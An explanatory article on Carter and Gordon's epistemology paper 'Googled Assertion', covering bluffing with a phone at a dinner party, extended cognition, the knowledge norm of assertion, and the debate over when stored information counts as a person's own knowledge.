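# Carter and Gordon's "Googled Assertion": asserting what one has just looked up

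## The paper's argument: three dinner guests and their devices

J. Adam Carter and Emma C. Gordon's *Googled Assertion* is a short paper in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. It is about the familiar practice of secretly looking up a fact on a phone and then stating it as though one had known it for years. Many people feel that something is wrong with this even when the fact is correct and the source is good. Carter and Gordon try to explain what is wrong, and why the same complaint does not seem to apply to certain other people who also read their answers off a device. They draw on a theory in the philosophy of mind that a notebook or a gadget can literally be part of a person's memory.

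*Googled assertion* (2017) appeared in the journal *Philosophical Psychology*, volume 30, issue 4, pages 486–497, and went online on 5 June 2017. (The publication list on the University of Glasgow's *Professor J Adam Carter* page has pages 490–501 instead.)

### What a speaker says and what a speaker implies

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry contrasts telling a friend that there is beer in the fridge, which is an assertion, with asking whether there is any, wishing there were some, or ordering the friend to put some in. Guessing is not assertion either, since someone who offers a guess does not vouch for it.

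An assertion can be criticised on grounds of manners or morals if it is rude, cruel or breaks a confidence. Epistemic criticism concerns how well placed the speaker is to know. Someone who announces tomorrow's weather on a hunch is open to epistemic criticism, even if they meant well and the forecast turns out to be right. A bluffer may deserve both moral and epistemic criticism. Carter and Gordon note that bluffs typically involve an intention to deceive, which can itself earn moral disapproval, but they set this aside to look for the epistemic fault.

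They find it in what the bluffer conveys without saying. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which introduced the term "conversational implicature". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. She has said nothing about the party, yet Alan gathers that she isn't coming. On Grice's account, Alan presumes that Barb is cooperating, which includes keeping to the point. Her answer would be beside the point unless she thought that work would keep her away, and she expects Alan to be able to see this. She has therefore implied that she isn't coming.

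An implicature can be false even when the speaker's words are true. If Barb does have to work but plans to come afterwards, she has misled Alan without lying to him. She could also have cancelled the implicature by adding that she might get away early, and Alan would then have had no reason to assume she wasn't coming.

### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Extended cognition is the view that a person's thinking and remembering can include things outside the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998) defended it in *The Extended Mind* with two characters who have since become standard examples in the debate. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook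 and walks there.

Inga plainly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since most of what anyone believes is stored in memory while they think about other things. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it all along too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, part of his belief was on paper. They add a twin who is internally identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes something different from Otto, though nothing in his head differs.

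These verdicts rest on what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, if part of the outside world functions, while a person works at a task, as a process that nobody would hesitate to call cognitive if it ran inside the head, then that part of the world belongs to the person's cognitive process.

A natural reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the theory, called this reply the "Otto 2-step" and answered that one could tell the same story about Inga, who would believe that her memory holds the address, consult it, and only then have a view about the street. Nobody describes Inga that way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Clark holds that Otto uses his notebook the same way. But reading one's own handwriting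 feels much more like looking something up than like remembering. Clark and Chalmers consider that difference shallow, while critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

### At the table

John wants to seem cultured. After dinner the talk turns to Mozart, whom everyone present except John knows about. One guest insists that Mozart wrote only one piano sonata in a minor key, No. 14. John searches on his iPhone under the table, finds the Wikipedia page, and says there is one other, No. 8, which Mozart wrote in Paris in the summer of 1778. (In the manuscript John calls it a concerto, which is presumably the authors' mistake and not his.) Everyone is impressed.

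Carter and Gordon call this a bluff. What John says is true, but by naming a city and a season he suggests that he knows a lot about Mozart, and he doesn't. Any guest could have exposed the bluff with one follow-up question, because John would have needed his phone to answer it.

Otto, at the same table, has been watching documentaries about Mozart and has filled pages of his notebook with facts. He glances at it as discreetly as John glanced at the phone, and adds that Mozart left Paris that September and travelled to Munich. He seems to be in the same trouble as John, because he too suggests that he knows a lot about Mozart but would have to check his notebook to answer a follow-up question.

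Carter and Gordon find that verdict unsatisfying. To show why, they suppose that everyone at the table learns how John and Otto each store and retrieve information, and what history each has with his device. They think that the more the guests learn, the stronger the sense that John has done something Otto has not. The argument depends on this intuition, which is their own and not based on a survey.

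Lilah, a third guest, has no illness to compensate for. She habitually puts all her appointments and deadlines into her Google calendar and reads them off a smart watch that she takes everywhere. Somebody asks when she is giving her talk at next week's workshop. She hasn't memorized any of her schedule, so she glances at the watch and answers that it is on Wednesday at 3:30, on the first floor, in room 1.17. Her prompt, exact answer suggests that she has her week in order. Carter and Gordon judge that she is not bluffing, and it is hard to disagree.

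It may be a little too easy to agree that Lilah is innocent. People expect one another to keep appointments in a diary, so few listeners would conclude from her answer that she had memorised hers. If the guests assume only that she has her schedule to hand, then what she implies is true on any theory of the mind, and her innocence is no evidence that the watch is part of her memory. The argument has to rely more on Otto's case, because people do expect knowledge about Mozart to be held in the head.

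The three guests are otherwise similar. None of them had the fact in biological memory before looking (though each has just read it by the time they speak), and none could add anything without looking again. Carter and Gordon deliberately have all three look discreetly. If John had held up the phone and read from it, he would have cancelled the suggestion that he knows about Mozart, much as Barb could cancel hers, and there would be no bluff to explain.

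### The argument, step by step

Carter and Gordon's reasoning comes to this:

1. By asserting what they did, John, Otto and Lilah each conversationally implied that they knew more about the subject.
2. A speaker who implies this falsely is bluffing, and a bluff of this kind is open to epistemic criticism.
3. Otto and Lilah do know more about their subjects. They have extended knowledge, which is knowledge a person has in virtue of information stored in a device that works as part of their memory. John has no further knowledge of Mozart, extended or otherwise.
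4. So only John is bluffing.

The contrast in the third step is between facts that John could come to know through his phone and the contents of Otto's notebook, which Otto already knows if the theory is right. It holds even though the phone can reach far more facts about Mozart than the notebook contains. Carter and Gordon trace the difference to cognitive integration, the close and habitual link between a person and a device. Otto and Lilah consult their devices automatically and without second thoughts, while John had to form a plan and then carry it out. Clark and Chalmers, who founded the theory, had drawn similar lines. They remarked that they would be much less ready to credit Otto with a standing belief if he were looking in a guidebook just once, and Clark held that mobile access to Google would not count as part of a person's mind.

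If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, the follow-up question is no longer a problem for him. He answers from memory when he turns the page, as Inga does when she thinks for a moment. But when John reaches for his phone again, he is just looking up another thing he doesn't know.

The opening claim, that John *implies* wider knowledge, is open to question. Carter and Gordon argue in a footnote that John meets Grice's conditions, because the guests can go on thinking him cooperative only if they presume that he knows other things about Mozart. That seems too strong. Alan has to suppose that Barb isn't coming, because otherwise her reply wouldn't answer the question. But the guests can think John cooperative without supposing that he knows anything else, since his remark is relevant and corrects a mistake, and a perfectly cooperative person might know only that one fact. They probably take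 him for an expert because people who state facts like this usually know others. Carter and Gordon could call this a misleading impression instead of an implicature, and the rest of their argument would go through much as before. But it would then be less clear why John's fault is epistemic, rather than the kind a man commits by wearing somebody else's medals.

John's motives may also explain some of a reader's readiness to blame him, since he is showing off, while Otto is joining in a conversation and Lilah is answering a question. Carter and Gordon can reply that the intention to deceive is a moral matter. They observe that a person who sets out to bluff may fail if he knows more than he thinks he does. A fairer comparison would be with a vain Otto who reads out his Mozart facts only to impress the other guests. On Carter and Gordon's account, he would be tiresome but not bluffing. That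 sounds right, although the intuition is weaker than the one about the original pair.

### What the argument assumes

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. It starts from the judgement that John is at fault in a way that Otto and Lilah are not, and proposes extended cognition as the explanation. It concludes that if extended cognition is true, John is bluffing and the other two are not. Carter and Gordon call the theory controversial and say that a conclusive defence of it is beyond the paper's scope. In a blog post from December of the same year, *What is Google Doing to Us?* (2017), they describe it as plausible and again decline to argue for it.

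A reader who thinks that memory is confined to the head can therefore accept the conditional and still have to explain Otto's case. They might say that Otto is bluffing after all, but that his illness excuses him. Or they might point to another difference between him and John, the obvious one being that Otto watched the documentaries and wrote the notes himself. One can give Otto credit for this history with the subject, which John lacks, without counting the notebook as part of his mind. Carter and Gordon would need to consider this explanation to show that theirs is the best one, and they do not.

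Carter and Gordon think John knows the fact he states. They write that Wikipedia is very reliable, and that anyone unconvinced can suppose he consulted a peer-reviewed music journal under the table instead. But he lacks the rest of the knowledge he seems to have. His case therefore seems to pose a problem for the view that knowing a fact is epistemically enough for asserting it, a dispute Carter and Gordon decline to enter here.

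Carter and Gordon write in the blog post that what matters is how people interact with information, wherever they keep it. They don't treat an assertion as bad just because it comes from a gadget, since that rule would count against all three guests. They allow that John would be much more like Otto if he had spent years editing a music wiki and went to it as automatically as Otto goes to his notebook. By the same reasoning, Otto would be bluffing as surely as John if he had picked up a stranger's notebook on the way to dinner.

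## Whether knowing a fact is enough to assert it

John knows that Mozart wrote Sonata No. 8 in a minor key, yet there seems to be something wrong with his saying so. This is a difficulty for the knowledge norm of assertion, a popular theory of when a person may assert something. According to its necessity half, a person is epistemically well placed to assert something only if they know it. According to its sufficiency half, anyone who knows something is epistemically well placed to assert it. Both halves concern the speaker's epistemic position, not whether the assertion is polite or moral.

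Most of the usual evidence for the knowledge norm concerns whether knowledge is necessary for assertion. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, give two standard examples. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both parts could be true. According to the norm, this is because the speaker asserts something while admitting that they aren't entitled to. And nobody without inside information should flatly tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost, however long the odds were. Some philosophers think assertion requires less than knowledge. Matthew Weiner requires only truth, while Jonathan Kvanvig and others require only good reasons. On the good-reasons view, a man who sees his friend's car outside the opera may say the friend is inside, even if the friend has parked there and gone for a walk.

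John knows what he asserts, so his case could be a counterexample only to the claim that knowledge is sufficient for assertion, not to the claim that it is necessary. Benton points out in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* (2016) that knowledge might always be required while some conversations require something further, such as certainty or knowledge on particular grounds. Only someone who thinks that knowledge is the one epistemic rule for assertion has to accept both claims. But John's case refutes the sufficiency claim only if he is in a poor epistemic position with respect to the fact about No. 8, and not just boastful or misleading.

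### The oncologist and the student

The best-known argument against the sufficiency half comes from Jennifer Lackey's *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011). In her case DOCTOR, Matilda has been an oncologist for fifteen years. Her patient Derek has had severe abdominal pain for a couple of weeks, so she orders an ultrasound and an MRI. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. The two have only a moment to talk before Derek's appointment, and Nancy says that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer without giving details or reasons. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

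Lackey thinks that Matilda knows this but isn't well placed to assert it. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it rests wholly on Nancy's word, and isolated, because she knows next to nothing else about the matter. Asserting something on this basis is usually harmless. But Matilda is Derek's oncologist, and Lackey holds that he has a right to expect her to be able to explain the diagnosis, at least in part. One response is to deny that Matilda knows. Carter and Gordon think this would rule out too much, since if the word of a reliable and competent informant isn't enough for knowledge, very little of what people learn from one another is knowledge.

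Benton objects that readers' verdicts on DOCTOR are unstable and may shift depending on whether Nancy is a student or a fellow oncologist, and on whether Derek wants the opinion of any qualified doctor or Matilda's own. In his main variant, Nancy is a fellow oncologist and sits in on the appointment. Matilda says the same words on the same basis, but this no longer seems objectionable, because Nancy is there to answer Derek's questions. Since Matilda knows no more about the diagnosis than in the original case, Benton concludes that her relation to the diagnosis can't have been what was wrong there.

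A defender of Lackey could say that an expert must know both the diagnosis and that somebody present can explain it. Benton replies that this concedes his point, since the defender finds no fault with Matilda's grasp of the diagnosis itself. He also thinks the requirement is too strict. Matilda could tell Derek that the diagnosis is not in doubt, admit that she hasn't had time to go through the results, and book another appointment to discuss them.

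Lackey had considered a similar admission and didn't think it would help. She thought Derek would still "rightly feel resentful, even incensed". Benton attributes any remaining resentment to moral or professional failings, and he seems to be right that resentment is a poor guide here. A patient could be just as angry with a doctor who had studied every scan but sent the diagnosis by text message.

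Lackey defended her cases again in *Assertion and Expertise* (2016), which followed Benton's paper in the same issue of the journal. She had already answered Peter Milne's related complaint that a speaker like Matilda fails only in her social role. She replied that institutions forbid such assertions because they are already epistemically bad, and Carter and Gordon endorse this reply. She argues that if medicine allowed specialists to base a diagnosis on a single colleague's word, patients would stop going to specialists.

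That prediction is hard to reconcile with medical practice. In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) describe a haematologist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her the underlying data only when they are difficult to interpret. In straightforward cases she gets only the result, and she tells the patient that he is anaemic. She could have analysed the data herself, but she would have wasted her time reaching the same answer. Sarah is an expert whose knowledge of the diagnosis is second-hand and isolated, yet there is nothing wrong with her assertion.

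Bird and Hills think the same is true of science in general. They imagine a physicist, Fabiola, who wants to establish a result and divides the work between two teams. One team shows by experiment that *p*, and the other proves that if *p* then *q*. Fabiola announces both results and the conclusion *q* to the press. She hasn't checked either team's work, and her own check would probably be less reliable than theirs. If Lackey is right, Fabiola shouldn't have asserted the two premises, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, shouldn't have asserted much of what he told the public in his televised COVID-19 briefings, since other people had done most of the analysis.

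Whitty is not a perfect example. The people in Lackey's cases know hardly anything about the matter beyond the one fact, but an epidemiologist reading out infection figures knows a good deal about what they mean and how people collect them. Fabiola, too, has heard something about how her teams got their results. Lackey could say that Whitty's and Fabiola's knowledge is second-hand but not isolated. She could not easily say this about Sarah, who has only the laboratory's result.

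Bird and Hills also point out an odd consequence of Lackey's view. Matilda may tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, because judging Nancy's reliability takes no expertise in oncology. She may add that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she may not tell him that he has cancer.

Bird and Hills don't share Lackey's intuition about DOCTOR, and speculate that this is because they benefit from a national health service. A patient who pays for an expensive specialist may reasonably expect the specialist to do the work. They give a similar explanation of another of Lackey's cases, in which a negligent NASA manager tells a congressional hearing what caused the *Challenger* disaster, relying only on what a co-worker told him. The committee had invited him to apply his expertise to that question. An engineer who mentions the same cause in passing, while testifying about nuclear reactors, does nothing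 wrong, though her knowledge is no better. Bird and Hills conclude that in science and medicine, knowing a fact is enough to assert it. They leave the matter open for ethics and aesthetics, where people may need to reach their own judgement.

The key of a piano sonata is a matter of record, and John can rely on an encyclopedia for it much as Sarah relies on her laboratory. Nobody invited him to the dinner as an expert. Everyone else at the table knows about Mozart and could explain the point to anyone who asked, so Benton's remedy is already in place. John is still bluffing, so his fault can't be the one that Benton's variant removes from Matilda's case.

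### If John owns up

Carter and Gordon imagine an objector asking why everyone in the story has to be so secretive, and reply that John wouldn't be bluffing if he said "I just looked it up." This reply also counts against using John to refute the sufficiency half. An open John would assert the same fact on the same evidence as a secretive John, so if only the secretive John is at fault, the fault isn't in how well placed he is to assert it. Matilda's case is the better counterexample because, if Lackey is right, she would still be at fault after owning up.

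### Three positions in six years

Carter and Gordon had rejected the sufficiency half twice before *Googled Assertion* came out. In 2011 they agreed with Lackey about DOCTOR and argued that Matilda lacks an understanding of why Derek's condition was diagnosed as it was. She needs this understanding so that she can informatively finish the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because…". It differs from a general understanding of cancer. Derek would be content to hear the diagnosis from someone who could interpret tests for pancreatic cancer and nothing else, but not from a world authority who hadn't looked at his results. It also differs from an understanding of why Derek fell ill, which a friend of his sister's might have. Carter and Gordon required understanding only for some assertions, and accepted that a person can say that a bird is yellow without understanding anything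 further.

Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Knowledge, Assertion and Intellectual Humility*, took a different route, partly because of Benton's criticisms. They imagine a doctor arguing with a mystic who thinks that a demon causes smallpox. The mystic suggests looking for common ground, and remarks that Western science and witchcraft both have long histories and thousands of practitioners. The doctor agrees, but adds that smallpox is not the result of a demon. Carter and Gordon find four claims about this reply plausible, although they can't all be true:

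1. There is something improper about the doctor's reply.
2. The doctor knows that what she says is true.
3. The impropriety is epistemic.
4. Anyone who knows something is epistemically well placed to assert it.

Carter and Gordon give up the fourth claim, whereas a defender of the sufficiency half would give up the third. They argue that intellectual humility sometimes requires people to hold back what they know, because saying it would destroy any chance of finding common ground from which the other person might come to believe the truth. A critic could object that this concerns the consequences of speaking, not how well placed the doctor is to speak. They reply that how well placed she is may depend partly on her listener's epistemic position. This stretches the idea of being well placed a long way, because the doctor's trouble is that the mystic won't be persuaded, and she would know no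 more about smallpox if he were easier to persuade.

In *Googled Assertion*, Carter and Gordon use neither argument and take no side. They cite Benton's view that one can't easily infer from a misleading implicature that the sufficiency half is false. Because they stay neutral, readers who think Matilda blameless can still accept the contrast between John and Otto. They also avoid a problem with Otto. If John's fault were a lack of understanding, Otto might be at fault too, because the dates and places in his notebook don't obviously amount to an understanding of Mozart.

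"Googled Assertion" is neutral on whether knowing a fact is enough to assert it, so it calls John's assertion epistemically criticisable without saying which epistemic rule he has broken. If knowing is enough, he broke none by asserting what he did, and the fault must lie in what he implied. In 2011, Carter and Gordon said that a speaker like Matilda misleads her listener because she lacks the credentials he expects of her, and that this lack is enough to explain why her assertion is improper. A neutral paper can't use that answer, so it needs some account of what a person must know to imply something.

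### Implying and letting people infer

Carter and Gordon suggest that John violates Grice's maxim of Quality. But that maxim forbids saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for, and John says something true for which he has good evidence. He violates the maxim only if it also covers what speakers imply, and only if he really implies that he knows more about Mozart rather than letting the guests infer it.

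John could have cancelled the suggestion that he was well informed about Mozart by adding that this was the only thing he knew about him, but that doesn't settle whether the suggestion is an implicature. A man with a Scottish accent can likewise add that he grew up in Leeds, and nobody would say that he had been implying otherwise. Haziza (2021), in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge*, describes a pattern that gives a more useful test, which is whether a hearer can ask how the speaker knows what he is supposed to have implied. Ann suggests a wine, and Bob replies that he doesn't drink cheap wine. Ann can ask how he knows that this wine is cheap, and it would be odd for Bob to wonder why she was asking. If a guest asked John how he knew that he was well informed about Mozart, John could fairly say that he had only mentioned a sonata.

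John does more than the man with the accent, since he wants the guests to draw the inference and adds "actually" and "interestingly" to encourage it. Even so, this looks more like exploiting an inference than implicating something in Grice's sense. Carter and Gordon could easily repair the example. If the host had asked whether anyone at the table knew much about Mozart, and John had replied with his remark about No. 8, the remark would answer the question only if he meant "yes". He would then have implied that he did as plainly as Barb implied that she wasn't coming to Paul's party.

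Philosophers disagree about what such an implicature requires of the speaker. Green (2017), in *An Epistemic Norm for Implicature*, argues that implicature, like assertion, has an epistemic norm, but that this norm can't be knowledge. Haziza argues that the norm is knowledge. If Ann asks whether her lottery ticket won, and Bob says "Sorry. Better luck next time" without having seen the result, he seems as much at fault as if he had told her outright that it lost.

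It makes little difference in John's case whether Carter and Gordon or Haziza is right. He knows that what he implies is false, so he would break any norm that required truth, good reasons or knowledge. The choice matters more for the would-be bluffer who knows more about Mozart than he thinks he does. On Carter and Gordon's account he does nothing epistemically wrong, but on Haziza's he does, because he didn't know that what he implied was true.

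Neutrality is also harder to maintain if, as Haziza thinks, an impermissible implicature makes the whole act of asserting impermissible. If someone says of an excellent student only that he never falls asleep in class, people will object that the speaker shouldn't have *said* it, not merely that they shouldn't have implied it. By that reasoning, John should not, on epistemic grounds, have asserted what he knew, which contradicts the sufficiency half. Defenders of the sufficiency half would have to judge the assertion and the implicature separately.

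In *No norm for (off the record) implicatures*, González de Prado (2023) argues that no special norm governs suggestions that speakers keep off the record. González de Prado compares a conversation to a tennis match, in which the players must agree on the score for the game to go on. Assertions go on the score, and speakers have to answer for them, but insinuations need not go on it. For example, Anne returns from an exhibition opening and says that the cocktail was excellent, insinuating that the exhibition was poor. If someone demands to know why she thought so, she can reply that she didn't say that, and the conversation continues. She may deserve moral or prudential criticism, but on this view she has broken no rule of the kind that governs assertion.

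John could defend himself in the same way, by pointing out that he only said when Mozart wrote the piece. If González de Prado is right, Carter and Gordon have not found an epistemic rule that John broke. Haziza answers that implicatures are harder to pin on a speaker, so it is easier to get away with breaking the norm, but that this doesn't show there is no norm. That is a fair point about evasive speakers in general, but it is less clear that it helps with Anne, who isn't lying about what she said.

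### Without the intent to deceive

Carter and Gordon's case for an epistemic fault is stronger if we leave out John's motives. Suppose he reads the Wikipedia page and sincerely believes he now knows a lot about Mozart, as people tend to after looking something up. He makes the same remark and gives the guests the same false impression. By Carter and Gordon's definition he is still bluffing, although the word sounds odd for somebody who means no harm. If the guests found out, they couldn't fairly call him dishonest, but they could call him overconfident, which is a criticism of how well he judges what he knows.

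The reverse can happen too. González de Prado mentions the familiar example of deceiving a killer who is looking for an innocent victim. Someone who sent the killer the wrong way by pretending to know the neighbourhood would deserve praise, but would still have implied knowledge they didn't have.

The complaint can hold even if John is sincere and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But his only epistemic mistake may be his belief about himself, a mistake he would have made even if he had kept quiet. By speaking, he leads the other guests to share that belief, and they may come to him the next time they have a question about Mozart.

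## When stored information counts as the speaker's own knowledge

If John is bluffing and Otto isn't, Otto must have extended knowledge of what is in his notebook, while the facts about Mozart on Wikipedia are only retrievable information for John, which he can look up but doesn't know yet. Inga's knowledge of the museum's address is internalised, since she holds it in biological memory.

The difference between extended knowledge and retrievable information can look very small. Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, point out that someone wearing a wristwatch is constantly able to know the time but doesn't constantly know it. Lilah might glance at her smart watch twice in a minute, first for the time and then for the room where her talk is. On Carter and Gordon's account, she found out the time from the first glance but already knew the room before the second.

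### Two tests for integration

Critics of extended cognition asked why the yellow pages shouldn't be part of the mind if a notebook can be. Clark answered with three conditions, which philosophers call the "trust and glue" conditions:

1. The device is reliably available, and the person typically uses it.
2. The person more or less automatically endorses what they find there, about as readily as they would a clear memory.
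3. The information is easy to get at when the person needs it.

An almanac that somebody opens a few times a year fails this test, while Otto's notebook and Lilah's calendar arguably pass it. John narrowly fails, mainly because he doesn't usually answer questions this way. He does have his phone with him, finds the page quickly and believes it without checking. Carter and Gordon also count it against him that he had to plan his search, but Otto must need some planning too, to read a notebook at a dinner table without anyone noticing.

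The philosopher Orestis Palermos proposes a different test, based on dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of how things change over time. On his view, a person and a device form one cognitive system only if each keeps affecting the other. Otto writes in his notebook, acts on what he reads there and then writes more, and Lilah does the same with her calendar. John fails the test because he only reads, so the influence runs one way.

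This requirement gives a clearer verdict on John, but it may be too strict for Otto. Record and Miller note that it appears to exclude him, and that Palermos is undecided about whether it can settle where a person's beliefs are, as opposed to their thought processes. At the table Otto only reads, like John, so Carter and Gordon have to count his earlier note-taking as part of the loop. That seems reasonable, but it means Otto differs from John in his history with the notebook rather than in anything he does at dinner.

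### The habitual Googler, the wiki editor and the joker

Carter and Gordon also consider a version of John who never tries to memorise anything and automatically Googles a range of trusted sites, as fluently as Otto turns to his notebook. He seems to meet all the trust-and-glue conditions, yet it would be surprising if this habit alone gave him extensive knowledge of Mozart. Carter and Gordon don't settle the case, but they doubt that he satisfies the parity principle, because it isn't clear what process in the head would correspond to Googling. They also say he fails the feedback test if the influence runs mainly from Google to him.

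Smart and Clowes (2021) point out in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge* that search engines can tailor their results to a person's search history, so a man who Googles all day can affect his source. This is a kind of feedback, but it doesn't justify crediting him with knowing things about Mozart that he has never read.

If John has spent years editing the music wiki he consults, he has a better claim to already know what is on it, and Carter and Gordon say he comes much closer to passing the feedback test. But suppose that last night another editor added a paragraph about Mozart's stay in Munich, and John reads it for the first time under the table. He probably knows what is in the entries he wrote, but he is only now learning what this paragraph says. A long two-way relationship with a source doesn't seem to be enough for knowing everything in it.

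Even if the notebook is part of Otto's memory, what it contains might not be knowledge. Carter and Gordon imagine a joker who swaps the dates of Mozart's sonatas in the notebook and then accidentally swaps them back. The dates are right again, but only by luck. This is a Gettier case, and most philosophers deny that a belief that is true by luck in this way is knowledge, even if the believer has good reasons for it. So Otto has extended memory without extended knowledge, and Carter and Gordon accept that he would then imply something false, as John does. By their definition he is bluffing, even though he is the victim of a prank and has done what he always does.

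In the ordinary case, Carter and Gordon think, Otto's notes are as good a basis for knowledge as biological memory. If the notebook were more prone to error than a normal memory, they say, it wouldn't satisfy the parity principle. That standard may exclude too many notebooks. Record and Miller discuss Kim Sterelny's objection that other people can get at external records and may want to tamper with them. An owner therefore has to guard a notebook in a way that people don't normally have to guard their memory.

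### Knowing too much

If integration is easy, people with phones know an implausible amount. Ludwig argues in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* that, on a view like Clark and Chalmers's, anyone who makes mobile internet access part of their cognitive routines has millions of standing beliefs, including beliefs about the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in southern Indonesia. Ludwig thinks the criteria meant to prevent this are flawed, and that defenders of the view must accept the result. This would be especially awkward for Carter and Gordon. If the habitual Googler already knows everything on Wikipedia about Mozart, he knows far more than Otto does, and his remark about No. 8 conveys only a small part of it.

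Counting searchable information as knowledge would also change what people can be blamed for. A 2018 review in NDPR, an online journal of philosophy reviews, discusses this. It covers *Extended Epistemology*, the collection that includes Record and Miller's chapter. Someone who doesn't know how to perform CPR isn't responsible for failing to give it to a stranger. But if the contents of a search engine are part of what people know, nobody with a phone could use that excuse.

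Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their conditions for most people, but they made an exception for anyone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That description fits more people now than it did in 1998. They added that information in a device counts less clearly as a person's belief if the person sometimes answers "I don't know" without consulting it. This excludes casual users but not habitual Googlers, who always consult the device before answering.

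The problem also arises without the internet, as Robert Rupert shows with an example that Record and Miller repeat. Otto can always reach a directory assistance operator, relies on the operator whenever he needs a phone number, and believes whatever number he hears. He meets the trust-and-glue conditions, but few people would say he already knows everyone's number.

### Trusting and checking

The trust condition also has implausible consequences. Record and Miller consider drivers who navigate by phone. A skilled driver reviews the route before setting off, compares the directions with road signs and ignores the phone while making a detour for petrol. Less careful drivers have followed their directions onto train tracks and into the ocean. According to the trust condition, the phone is a better candidate for being part of the careless driver's mind than the careful driver's, which can't be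 right. Record and Miller also hold that people should check more when more is at stake. If so, the same phone could stop being part of a responsible driver's mind whenever the journey became dangerous.

Clark had conceded part of this in reply to Sterelny. If Otto grew suspicious and started double-checking his notebook, Clark said, it would no longer count so straightforwardly as part of his mind. Clark thought such occasions were rare, but Record and Miller argue that they are common. Biological memory seems to remain part of a person's mind even when the person doubts it. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a blog post, describes a normal man called Dotto who always recalls the right name when he sees a face but never trusts his memory, which is surely still part of his mind.

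Clark's concession has a perverse result at the dinner party. If Otto carefully double-checks his note about Munich before he speaks, his notebook may at that moment be only an external tool. He would then be bluffing, while a more gullible Otto who didn't check would not be.

Record and Miller's argument is stronger against phones than against Otto's notebook, because their drivers rely on maps that other people compiled, while Otto reads his own notes. He should sometimes check those too, but people should also sometimes check their memories, and a defender of extended cognition could say that a notebook can be doubted and still be part of the mind. Record and Miller observe that Clark could have made this reply and didn't. They also think that giving up the trust condition would seriously weaken the theory.

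Clark later suggested that people can be careful without stopping to check, because unconscious processes keep track of how reliable a source is. Record and Miller answer that a responsible driver may have to consciously ask what is wrong with a route and try to explain it. Requiring this for knowledge is demanding, though it may be a good rule for drivers. According to NDPR's summary of Duncan Pritchard's account, a child could gain knowledge by looking through night vision glasses without reflecting on the process.

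Lukas Schwengerer finds the same conflict in web searching. He thinks a good searcher examines the results critically instead of taking the first one, and so doesn't endorse them automatically. To resolve the conflict, he treats trust as one of several dimensions of integration, an idea he takes from Richard Heersmink. A tool that is always available, easy to use or suited to the searcher's needs might make up for low trust. Smart and Clowes doubt that this will work, because some of the other dimensions carry risks too. A search engine that tailors its results to the user may give biased ones, and people tend to believe information they find easy to process.

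Smart and Clowes prefer that people first check whether a source is reliable for a given purpose. Once they know that it is, they can trust it automatically, as they would trust a friend. Smart and Clowes tested Google's direct answers with ten history questions, and all ten answers were correct to the best of their knowledge, though they admit that this is too few to generalise from. Around 2016, Google had given Michael Lynch a creationist answer when he asked what happened to the dinosaurs. Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020 and got an answer about a mass extinction. This is reassuring about Google in 2020, but as they acknowledge, a source can also get worse, and then earlier checks no longer justify trusting it.

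Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, in a chapter that NDPR describes, argue that a person needs some independent assurance that an external resource is reliable. Otto would have difficulty getting this assurance, because relying on the notebook for it would be circular and his biological memory is unreliable.

John could easily follow the advice by satisfying himself over the years that Wikipedia is reliable about composers. This would help explain how he knows about No. 8 after reading the page, but not how he could have known about it beforehand or how he could know the rest of what Wikipedia contains about Mozart.

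### Having learned it before

A rival explanation of the verdicts on the three guests, which doesn't require an extended mind, is that Otto and Lilah had already learned and recorded their information, while John first came across the fact about No. 8 when he searched for it. None of the philosophers above explains the verdicts by this difference alone.

Clark and Chalmers listed, as one feature of Otto's case, that he had consciously endorsed the information in the past and that it was in the notebook for that reason. But they called it arguable whether belief requires past endorsement, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. According to Record and Miller, they dropped the requirement in later work, though something like it seems necessary to avoid counting the contents of a phone directory as a person's beliefs.

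Suppose that while Otto is asleep, a friend fills ten pages of his notebook with facts about Mozart. At dinner Otto opens the notebook, trusts it as usual and reads one of the facts aloud. The notebook still meets the trust-and-glue conditions, and he has been writing in it for years. Yet he seems to know no more about Mozart than John does. Requiring past endorsement explains this, but neither of the tests for integration clearly does.

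Past endorsement isn't enough by itself, however. A man who has forgotten everything from a course on Mozart he took forty years ago might find his old notes in his coat pocket. He accepted every word when he wrote them, but if he secretly reads one out, he seems to be bluffing. Lilah's calendar suggests that past endorsement may not be necessary either. If a colleague has added a meeting that she hasn't seen, she can read out the time without bluffing, although she never endorsed it. Her case is weaker evidence, because most people expect her only to have her schedule to hand.

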